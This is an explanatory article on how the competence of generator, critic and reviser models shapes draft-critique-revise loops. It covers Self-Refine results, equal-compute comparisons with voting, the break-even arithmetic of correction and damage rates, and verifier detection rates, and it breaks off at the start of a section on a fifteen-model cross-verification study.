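# How generator and reviewer competence affects draft, critique and revise loops for language models

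## Drafting, reviewing and revising: the loop and its roles

A draft, critique and revise loop produces work in stages: a first version, comments on its faults, and a new version that responds to them. Editors and authors work this way, as do programmers who review one another's code before release. In recent years researchers have built the same loop with language models, with or without people in it. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proof, describes AI systems for mathematics as increasingly reliant on repeated generation, critique and revision.

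The loop does not always help. A reviewer can miss errors in a bad draft or object to a good one, and the reviser can introduce errors into correct steps. How often this happens depends on who fills each role and how good they are at it.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) well across a huge body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions. A user supplies a prompt, and the model writes a reply one token at a time. Because the reply depends on the prompt, the same model can write a draft when given a task, and can criticise that draft when given the task, the draft and a request to find mistakes. Most systems also pick each token partly at random, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different replies.

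The *generator* is the model or person who writes the first draft. A *critic* describes what is wrong with the draft, while a *verifier* only judges it correct or incorrect. *Reviewer* covers both. The *reviser*, which many papers call the "refiner" or "actor", rewrites the draft using the review. When one model fills all three roles with no outside information, the loop is *self-review*. Most papers call this "intrinsic self-correction", which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, defines as revision without new external evidence. An *external check* is feedback that does not depend on a reviewer's judgement, such as the result from a test run, a calculator or a proof checker. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, point out that a model that improves after outside feedback has not shown that it could find its own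 mistakes, which is a good reason to keep self-review and external checks separate. They also note that in some loops the model rereads its answer and revises it without a written critique.

A loop also needs a stopping rule, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics system with three components, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, all running on the company's Gemini model. In the flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), a correct solution goes out as the answer, one that needs minor fixes goes to the Reviser, and a critically flawed one goes back to the Generator, which starts again. The Verifier therefore does a critic's work too. The cycle ends when the Verifier approves a solution or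 the attempts reach a preset limit, so Aletheia can finish without an answer. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those answers right. Accuracy figures for a loop that can stop without answering are not directly comparable with those for a loop that must submit its latest draft.

### A schedule with two mistakes

In an example from *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026), the task is to plan a morning of meetings in San Francisco, starting from the Castro at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is on Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30. The generator's draft scheduled Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20.

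Both meetings in the draft are wrong. Ronald's lasts 60 minutes, which is 15 too few, and Nancy's starts 25 minutes before she is free. Yang and colleagues gave the draft to two critic models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The small critic identified only that Ronald's meeting was too short, while the large one also identified that Nancy's fell outside her available hours. The partial critique scored 4 on the researchers' five-point scale, and the full one scored 5.

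A reviser who acts only on the partial critique will extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45 and, to keep the 20-minute gap for travel, push Nancy's back to 11:05. That plan is better than the draft but still fails, because Nancy is not free until 11:15. The benchmark gives zero to any plan that breaks a constraint, so a true and useful comment would not have raised the score. With the full critique, the reviser can easily fix the plan by scheduling Ronald from 9:30 to 10:45 and Nancy from 11:15 to 11:45.

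A good reviser might reach the same plan from the partial critique. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a generator G drafts y₀ = G(x) for a task x, a critic C returns the critique f = C(x, y₀), and a reviser R produces the revision R(x, y₀, f). Because the reviser also receives the original task, it may account for Nancy's hours while moving her meeting. How much a critic's omission affects the result therefore depends on the reviser.

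Their prompts contain a second schedule, this time with a complete revision. The draft has the planner wait in the Castro until 7:30 in the evening to meet Kevin, then meet Emily at 8:08 and Joseph at 9:09, hours after both have stopped being available. The critique identifies the two clashes but suggests no fix. The revised plan moves Joseph and Emily to the middle of the day and leaves Kevin for last, and all four meetings fit. Small changes to the two bad entries would not have worked. The critique did not mention that the long wait for Kevin caused both clashes, so the reviser had to work that out.

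### Self-Refine

The loop became well known among language model researchers through Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SELF-REFINE*. It is a self-review method that uses one model M, no extra training, and three prompts, each with a few worked examples. The algorithm runs as follows, where ‖ means joining texts end to end.

1. Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x), where x is the task and p_gen the drafting prompt.
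2. Critique: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t), where y_t is the current draft.
3. Stop if the critique contains a signal to stop, or if the loop has run its allotted number of rounds (at most four in the experiments). Return y_t.
4. Otherwise revise: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t). The reviser sees every earlier draft and critique.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new draft.

The worked examples steer the critic towards feedback that is specific (it points to a phrase or line) and actionable (it names a change to make). Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time.

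| Task | What the score reflects | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Share of variables well named | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
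| Constrained generation | Coverage of required concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Share of programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Share of problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The gains range from zero to nearly fifty points. They are large on tasks scored by which output a judge preferred, and close to zero on school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

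The before and after figures in the dialogue row add up to 100 for every model, so they are probably shares of a head-to-head comparison, in which the judge preferred GPT-4's revised reply about three times in four. These shares don't measure how good either reply was. The paper's headline gain of about 20 points averages them with gains in accuracy, which mixes two different quantities. In a blind comparison of dialogue replies, the paper's own authors preferred the revised version 48% of the time and the first draft 20%, and had no preference in the rest.

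Madaan and colleagues blame the weak mathematics result on the critic, but that explains only part of it. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems, yet about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every complaint was justified, it passed about three quarters of its own errors. In a further test, the models revised an answer only when an outside source with access to the right answers had marked it wrong. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4, so roughly seven errors in eight remained even when the source identified every wrong answer.

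The researchers also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. They attributed 33% to feedback that misplaced the error, 61% to feedback that proposed a wrong fix, and only 6% to a reviser that misapplied good feedback. The largest group matters because proposing the right fix is closer to solving the problem than to spotting a mistake in it.

The effect of the critique's content varied by task. On sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to say the opposite, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On code optimisation, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Gains shrank with further rounds. Averaged over the models, the code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round and to 28.8 after three.

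These earlier results come from models that are long out of date. Results with newer models are mixed. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Output Critique* that one round of Self-Refine lowered the average score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks from 69% to 61%, while Stav and colleagues pooled results from five recent models and found gains from self-review on every benchmark they tried.

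### The same computation, spent on fresh attempts

A gain over the first draft does not by itself show that criticism helped, because the loop also uses more computation. A simpler way to use that computation is to put the same question to the model several times and keep the most common answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts seven model calls for a draft followed by three rounds of critique and revision, so the fair comparison is a majority vote over seven independent attempts. Because calls differ in length, Mirzaei made this an *equal-compute comparison* by matching the number of tokens each method generated.

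Comparing methods at equal token use can change the verdict on Self-Refine. In Mirzaei's tests on competition mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters got 66.7% right in a single attempt and 66.7% after Self-Refine, which used nearly five times as many tokens. A vote among fresh attempts using the same number of tokens as Self-Refine got 73.0%. Across three model sizes and two benchmarks, Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower than the vote. Mirzaei tested only small models, not frontier systems.

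For larger models the evidence conflicts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting beat repeated revision on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and that simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), which tested a different set of open models, found that revision beat voting at matched computation. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-style proof problems, outscoring its base model even when the base model used more computation. They could not precisely control Aletheia's total computation, but this is still the best evidence among these results that a loop can justify the computation it uses.

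Voting is also limited to tasks where separate answers can match, such as those with numerical answers, so it can't choose among essays. For open-ended work, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output with four fresh ChatGPT samples, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four. This is a hard test to pass, but it doesn't equalize compute, since four rounds of Self-Refine can take nine calls, compared with four for the samples.

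### What "competence" means in a loop

Drafting, finding errors and revising are separate skills, and a model or person may have one without the others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured them separately in three older models on 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics benchmark. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and corrected 29%. A DeepSeek model got 94% of its first answers right, by far the most of the three, but corrected only 17% of its errors, of which there were just 30.

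A model can correct more errors than it detects because Li tested detection and correction separately. When asked for a corrected solution, a model can solve the problem again from scratch and reach the right answer without ever having judged the first one wrong. The 82% for GPT-3.5 may also overstate its skill as a reviewer. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, even though a good reviewer must also leave correct work alone.

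Madaan and colleagues saw a similar split in Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. It could write first drafts but struggled to produce usable feedback, and when it received good feedback it often repeated its old output. When ChatGPT reviewed and revised Vicuna's mathematics drafts, the share of problems solved rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, still far below the 74.8% that ChatGPT solved alone.

The generator and the reviewer can each be strong or weak at the task, which gives four pairings. When both are strong, the draft has few errors to find, and the reviewer may miss the same ones the generator did, especially if the two are the same model. It is then unclear whether a review is worth the effort. When a weak reviewer checks a strong generator, as a person might check a system that outperforms them, the value of the review depends on whether the reviewer can spot errors in a draft they could not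 have written, and on how much harm their mistaken objections do. A strong reviewer has many real errors to point out in a weak generator's draft, but might do better to write a new one from scratch. When both are weak, the draft needs the most fixing, and perhaps neither can fix it unless an external check supplies what the reviewer lacks.

In each pairing, either the generator or the reviewer can revise the draft. In Rethlas, a proof-writing system from *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the agent that wrote the proof also rewrites it after each failed review, whereas ChatGPT did the rewriting for Vicuna. A weak generator is at a much greater disadvantage if it must act on excellent criticism itself than if the reviewer revises the draft. Yang and colleagues varied the size of the model in one role at a time and found that the reviser's size generally mattered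 far more than the critic's.

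## When corrections outweigh damage: the arithmetic of revision

A round of review and revision turns some wrong drafts right and some right drafts wrong. Comparing accuracy before and after the round gives only the difference between these two counts. With separate counts, we can work out which generators a given reviewer and reviser will help and which they will harm.

### One round

Suppose a generator drafts answers to N tasks, and a fixed rule marks each answer right or wrong. The baseline accuracy p₀ is the share of right drafts. One round turns a share c of the wrong drafts right (the correction rate) and a share γ of the right drafts wrong (the damage rate). There are (1 − p₀)N wrong drafts to correct and p₀N right drafts to damage, so accuracy after the round is

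p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c

and the change in accuracy is

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting and not a theory of how models behave. It holds for any set of tasks, as long as the same yes-or-no rule scores every item before and after the round. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, which gives the break-even condition:

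c > γ · p₀/(1 − p₀).

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. It is 3 at a baseline of 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At a 95% baseline, a reviser must therefore correct wrong drafts at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. Since the correction rate c cannot exceed 1, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the reviser corrects every error.

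Zhang's transition counts for open models show how much the baseline matters. The required correction rate in the table below is calculated from these counts and the break-even condition.

| Model and task | Baseline | Damage rate | Correction rate required | Correction rate achieved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
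| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no reading questions | 85.8% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, yet it gained 25 points while the larger one's score fell, because the smaller model had few right answers to lose. Its 17.4% baseline is far below what this model usually scores on such problems, probably because of the test set-up, so the size of the gain should be treated with caution. Olmo had the lowest correction rate of the four models and still gained, because it kept nearly all its right answers.

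Liu and Meng (2026) independently derived the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. Across seven models and three datasets, they found that self-review avoided a loss only where the damage rate was below 0.5%. That cut-off can't be a general rule, since two models in the table gained with damage rates above 4%. A cut-off near zero makes sense only for models that are already right most of the time.

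The condition also gives corrected and spoiled answers equal weight. Zhang gives a more general version that weights a spoiled answer λ times as heavily as a corrected one and also counts the extra computation against revision. Leaving computation aside, the required correction rate is λ times higher. Olmo corrected 96 answers and spoiled 40, so its revisions stop being worthwhile if a spoiled answer matters more than 2.4 times as much as a corrected one, as it easily could in medicine or accounting.

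Published results often don't allow this kind of calculation, because they give only the totals. Reitich shows that a well-known 2023 result, in which GPT-4 lost accuracy by reviewing its own work, is compatible with any correction rate from 0 to 100%.

### Separating the reviewer from the reviser

The rates c and γ describe the reviewer and reviser together. To separate them, consider a simple loop in which the reviewer flags some drafts, the reviser rewrites only those, and the rest go out unchanged. A wrong draft becomes right only if the reviewer flags it (probability d, the detection rate) and the reviser then fixes it (probability r, the repair rate). A right draft becomes wrong only if the reviewer flags it by mistake (probability a, the false alarm rate) and the reviser then spoils it (probability b, the breakage rate). So

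c = d · r and γ = a · b.

For illustration, a reviewer with d = 0.7 and a = 0.2 and a reviser with r = 0.5 and b = 0.3 give c = 0.35 and γ = 0.06. The results below are for 1,000 drafts from a weaker generator and 1,000 from a stronger one.

| | Generator at 60% | Generator at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer flags | 280 | 35 |
| Flagged wrong drafts that the reviser fixes | 140 | 17.5 |
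| Right drafts | 600 | 950 |
| Right drafts that the reviewer flags | 120 | 190 |
| Flagged right drafts that the reviser spoils | 36 | 57 |
| Accuracy after the round | 70.4% | 91.05% |

The same reviewer and reviser raise the weaker generator's accuracy by ten points but lower the stronger one's by four. When the weaker generator writes the drafts, 70% of those the reviewer flags are wrong. When the stronger one writes them, only 16% of the flagged drafts are wrong, so the reviser mostly rewrites drafts that were already correct.

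With the stronger generator, accuracy would fall to 94.3% even if the reviewer caught all 50 errors and the reviser fixed every one, because the round would still spoil 57 right answers. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 6% would be enough to break even with nothing else changed. With the weaker generator, catching every error would help more than eliminating false alarms, adding 60 right answers per thousand rather than saving 36.

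Putting the four rates into the break-even condition gives

(d/a) · (r/b) > p₀/(1 − p₀).

The ratio d/a measures how well the reviewer tells wrong drafts from right ones, and r/b measures how much more often the reviser fixes a flagged draft than spoils one. In the example, these ratios are 3.5 and about 1.7, and their product is 5.8. This reviewer and reviser therefore help any generator that produces fewer than 5.8 right drafts for every wrong one, which is a baseline accuracy below about 85%. A reviewer that flags right and wrong drafts equally often has a d/a of 1 and contributes nothing, however many errors it catches.

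Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derived the same decomposition and measured its terms. In their loop, a program compared models' claims about chemical compounds with reference databases. When a claim failed, the program gave the model the correct value and prompted it to answer again. For molecular formulas, the models' initial error rate was 22%. The program caught 82% of the errors, and the models corrected 97% of those. These rates predict a final error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. Because the predicted and observed rates came from the same runs, their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the formula can forecast a new case.

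Another of their experiments shows what happens when d/a falls to 1. The database check caught only 19% of errors in formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged a value when the model's repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models, the new check flagged 94% of all values and also 94% of the correct ones. The check also provided no reference value, so the models had to guess again, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were right.

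The formula c = d · r fails when the reviser also changes drafts that nobody flagged. If r′ and b′ are the repair and breakage rates for those drafts, the full expressions are

c = d·r + (1 − d)·r′ and γ = a·b + (1 − a)·b′.

The extra terms can be large. In Li's tests, Claude 3 Haiku made 43 corrections, at least 28 of them to solutions it had not flagged. The simple version works for Self-Refine only if the critic reliably gives the stop signal when it considers a draft correct.

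### Many rounds

If c and γ stay the same from one round to the next, the accuracy p_t after t rounds follows a simple rule:

p_{t+1} = p_t(1 − γ) + (1 − p_t)c = c + (1 − c − γ)p_t.

Let p* be the accuracy at which another round changes nothing. Setting p_{t+1} = p_t = p* and solving gives

p* = c/(c + γ).

Subtracting p* from both sides of the rule gives p_{t+1} − p* = (1 − c − γ)(p_t − p*). Each round multiplies the distance from p* by the same factor, so

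p_t = p* − (1 − c − γ)^t (p* − p₀).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, writing CL for 1 − γ and CS for c. They assume that a model is more likely to end up right when it starts from a right answer than from a wrong one, so 1 − γ is greater than c. The factor then lies between 0 and 1, and accuracy moves steadily towards p*.

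In the worked example, p* = 0.35/0.41, or about 85.4%, and each round closes 41% of the remaining distance.

| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.8% | 62.6% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| 60% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| 95% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% |

The accuracy of the first draft affects how long the loop takes to reach its limit, but only the reviewer and reviser determine what that limit is. If the loop runs long enough, a strong generator paired with a mediocre reviewer and reviser will end up with mediocre work.

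The limit is also the break-even baseline. A round leaves accuracy unchanged when (1 − p₀)c = p₀γ, which gives p₀ = c/(c + γ). Revision raises accuracy for generators that start below this level and lowers it for those that start above. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is accurate for generators that start below it, but it is a lower bound for those that start above. If the rates are constant, one trial round shows whether further rounds will help, because a loop that loses accuracy in its first round will keep losing it.

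Individual answers keep changing after overall accuracy has settled. In the example, when accuracy is at its limit, each round corrects about 5% of all drafts and spoils another 5%. A user who stops after ten rounds may therefore get a different answer from one who stops after eleven.

A perfect verifier removes the damage. It flags every wrong draft and no right ones, so γ = 0, c = r and the formula becomes

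p_t = 1 − (1 − r)^t (1 − p₀).

With a repair rate of one half, a generator that starts at 60% reaches 80% after one round, 90% after two and nearly 99% after five, and approaches 100% with further rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues simulated this case by stopping work on a problem as soon as the model produced a right answer. The resulting score is close to pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Accuracy approaches 100% only if every error has a real chance of repair. In the Self-Refine tests, most mathematics errors survived even when the models were told which answers were wrong.

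### How well the curves fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reading. They estimated p₀, c and γ from a single round of self-review, then compared the curve predicted by the formula with each model's measured accuracy over five rounds. The reviewing prompt only repeated the question, so no critic wrote comments.

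The predicted and measured curves lie close together, and accuracy approaches the limit without passing it. In another test on Llama3-8B, the researchers set the initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers the model started from. Accuracy converged on the same level each time. This is good evidence for the least intuitive part of the theory, though the researchers judged the fit by eye and gave no measure of error. They also ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, including all eight datasets for GLM4-9B and all eight models on one dataset of yes/no questions.

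There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In these tests the model saw only its latest answer, so its chance of correcting or spoiling its answer to a particular question should not have changed between rounds. The average over a dataset can still change, because the easy errors are corrected first and the hard ones remain. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models an extreme version, in which a verifier can detect some errors but can never detect others. The loops in that paper retrain a model on the corrections instead of revising drafts, but the same arithmetic applies.

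Suppose a verifier can detect half of a generator's errors, the reviser fixes 70% of the detectable ones in each round, and neither does any damage. After three rounds, 51% of the errors remain, and the share never falls below half. Applying the formula with the first round's average correction rate of 35% held constant gives 27% after three rounds and eventually none.

Li's results on repeated self-review, in which each model had up to three rounds to fix its wrong solutions, fit this pattern. If the single-attempt correction rates had stayed constant, GPT-3.5 would have fixed 61% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 64% and the DeepSeek model 42%. They fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. The formula predicts the results reasonably well for the two weaker models but badly for DeepSeek, the strongest, which made hardly any progress after the first round. The DeepSeek estimate is rough because the model made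 so few errors, but a strong model's few remaining errors may well be ones it can't fix even with repeated attempts. This also means c tends to fall as p₀ rises, which makes it even harder for a strong generator to break even.

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) avoided the averaging problem by applying the same formula to each question separately. They ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 80 rounds of checking and rewriting on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy quickly reached a high level on some of the hard problems, quickly settled with many answers still wrong on others, and was still rising slowly on one at the end. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

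A limit below 50% can still be useful if the loop runs many times in parallel. Liu and colleagues point out that right answers all agree while wrong answers tend to differ, so the right one can win a vote without a majority. The model had failed nine of the 60 problems even with a vote over 128 fresh attempts, and voting across 64 runs of the loop solved five of them. The loop used far more compute, however, since 64 runs of 80 rounds take around ten thousand model calls per problem.

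The stopping rule affects the result too. Liu and colleagues also tried a loop that accepted a solution after five approvals in a row and gave up after ten rejections in a row, and it solved only two of the nine problems. If each check catches a wrong solution with probability d, the solution passes five independent checks with probability (1 − d)⁵. They proved that if this probability is at least the repair rate r, a simplified loop that never gives up will turn a wrong solution into a right final answer at most half the time. With d = 0.7, the chance of passing all five checks is about 0.2%. With d = 0.2 it is 33%, and few revisers could achieve a higher repair rate than that on hard problems.

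Rates can also shift suddenly between rounds. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed DeepSeek-R1 through repeated self-review on 1,000 problems scored against checklists. In the first revision, 1.4% of answers (apparently counted by checklist item) went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong, a correction rate of about 3% and a damage rate of about 6%. In the second revision, the rates were 14% and 43%. At the first round's rates, 43% of answers would have been right after the second revision, but only 33% were. The model also wrote much less reasoning after its first turn, which may be part of the reason.

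*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a paper on redirecting a model's reasoning, reports a milder exception. Over three rounds of correction, Qwen3-8B's average score peaked at the second round and dipped at the third. With constant rates and 1 − γ greater than c, accuracy can only move in one direction, so it should not peak. But the dip was small, and the smaller Qwen3-4B kept improving.

### Llama 3.2 and Mistral exchange solutions

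Reitich's main experiment shows how much the rates depend on which model helps which. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt.

| | Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions | Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 49 | 64 |
| Wrong, then right | 32 | 263 |
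| Right, then wrong | 114 | 10 |
| Right both times | 305 | 163 |
| Correction rate | 39.5% | 80.4% |
| Damage rate | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 started with 81 wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so it would have lost accuracy even if it had corrected every error. Mistral started with 327 wrong answers and changed ten right answers to wrong ones, so correcting just over 3% of its errors would have been enough to keep its accuracy from falling. The difference in starting accuracy explains part of the contrast, but the correction and damage rates both changed in Mistral's favour when the roles were reversed.

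With Llama 3.2's help, Mistral gained 50 points and solved 426 problems, only seven more than the 419 Llama 3.2 had solved alone. Giving the work to the stronger model in the first place would have provided almost all the benefit.

The experiment tests advice, not critique. The helper never saw the other model's draft, and nobody flagged errors or commented on a draft. Reitich asked the second model only to solve the problem with the helper's solution in view, not to check that solution, so there is no detection rate or false alarm rate to measure. The damage rate reflects how often a wrong example led a model away from an answer it could reach alone. If Mistral's solutions were as accurate as its own answers, about two in three were probably wrong, and a complete wrong solution is easy to copy. A weak critic might do less harm, since it can point to a suspicious step without proposing a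 whole alternative. The result is a reason for caution about showing weak work to a strong model, but it doesn't show whether weak critics are useful.

### The rates depend on the prompt and the tasks

A small change in a prompt's wording can determine whether revision raises or lowers accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that asking Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on school mathematics problems pushed the limit of its accuracy over repeated rounds below where it started, so it got worse with each round. Liu and Meng found that telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut the damage rate, the share of right answers spoiled in a round, from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% damage rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. Removing the damage prevented the loss, but a larger gain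 would also need a higher correction rate.

Zhang compared five revision instructions on 11 models, starting each time from the same first answers to yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more damage than corrections.

Extra material in the prompt can also lead a model to break more working drafts. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. Given only the task and the program, the model broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the task, the model broke 100. The experiment used only working programs, so it didn't test whether Mistral's material would help repair broken ones.

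The correction and damage rates can also rise together with little effect on accuracy. In another of Reitich's tests, a Qwen 2.5 model chose among four answers from Llama 3.2 to each of 200 mathematics problems. Shuffling the answers, so that the baseline answer no longer always came first, raised the correction rate from 26% to 35% and the damage rate from 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems.

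The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich estimated c and γ for Mistral with Llama 3.2's help on arithmetic problems with five depths of nesting. On new problems with the same mix of depths, the estimates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When each depth was evaluated separately, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points. The overall rates had worked on the original mix partly because errors at different depths cancelled out.

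Measured rates can still support a sensible decision when the effect is large. When Llama 3.2 was given Mistral's solutions, rates measured on two sets of problems correctly predicted a loss of accuracy at every depth on a third set. Under a rule that used Mistral's solutions only when the rates predicted a gain, they would have been left out, and accuracy would have been 20 points higher.

Rates from separate steps are harder to combine. Reitich built a chain in which Mistral answered a problem, answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and then passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to check and fix. Multiplying the rates of the two later steps assumes that Qwen 2.5 is equally likely to break any right answer and equally likely to fix any wrong one, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. On one new set of problems, predictions from the overall rates missed the final accuracy by 12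 points for pairs of linear equations and 11 points for the deepest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 2 and 6 points.

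## What makes errors easy or hard for a reviewer to find

A reviewer's detection rate d and false alarm rate a depend on the task, on how good the generator is, and on how closely the reviewer's mistakes resemble the generator's. In one experiment, the same verifier caught about two thirds of the wrong answers from one generator and about a sixth of those from another.

### When checking is easier than producing

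Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer impractically long, but checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as an example of "verification asymmetry", where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one.

Some puzzles have the same property. In 3-SAT, the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nine variables, which allow 512 combinations. The proposed answer made g true and both f and a false, which breaks the condition "not g, or f, or a". A reviewer can confirm this by looking up three values. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations a solver may have to try, while the checking work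 grows only with the number of conditions.

Checking a sum takes about as much work as computing it, because the obvious way to find a wrong digit is to add the numbers again. Factual questions are similar, since a reviewer who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the draft has it right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verification helped most with Sudoku, 3-SAT and two sets of mathematics problems, and less with general knowledge, specialist science and matrix multiplication. The paper attributes the matrix result to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. However, multiplying both sides by a random vector usually exposes a wrong product with far less arithmetic than recomputing it, though the models may not have used this method.

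Language models can miss errors that are easy to check with a program. *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) describes tests on vehicle routes with planted faults. Models detected capacity errors at a high rate but almost none of the broken time windows and distance limits, although a short program could find all of these errors. A reviewer can check capacity by adding up the loads, but checking a time window requires working out the arrival time at each stop from all the stops before it, and one mistake makes the result wrong. The small critic of the San Francisco schedule had the same trouble with Nancy's available hours.

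### Fifteen models check one another's answers

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the researchers drew eight of those answers for the verifiers to judge, half right and half wrong where possible. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the answer key.

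The study reports a true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and a true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These convert directly:

d = TNR and a = 1 − TPR.

The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its solve rate, the average share of attempts that succeeded across all the models.

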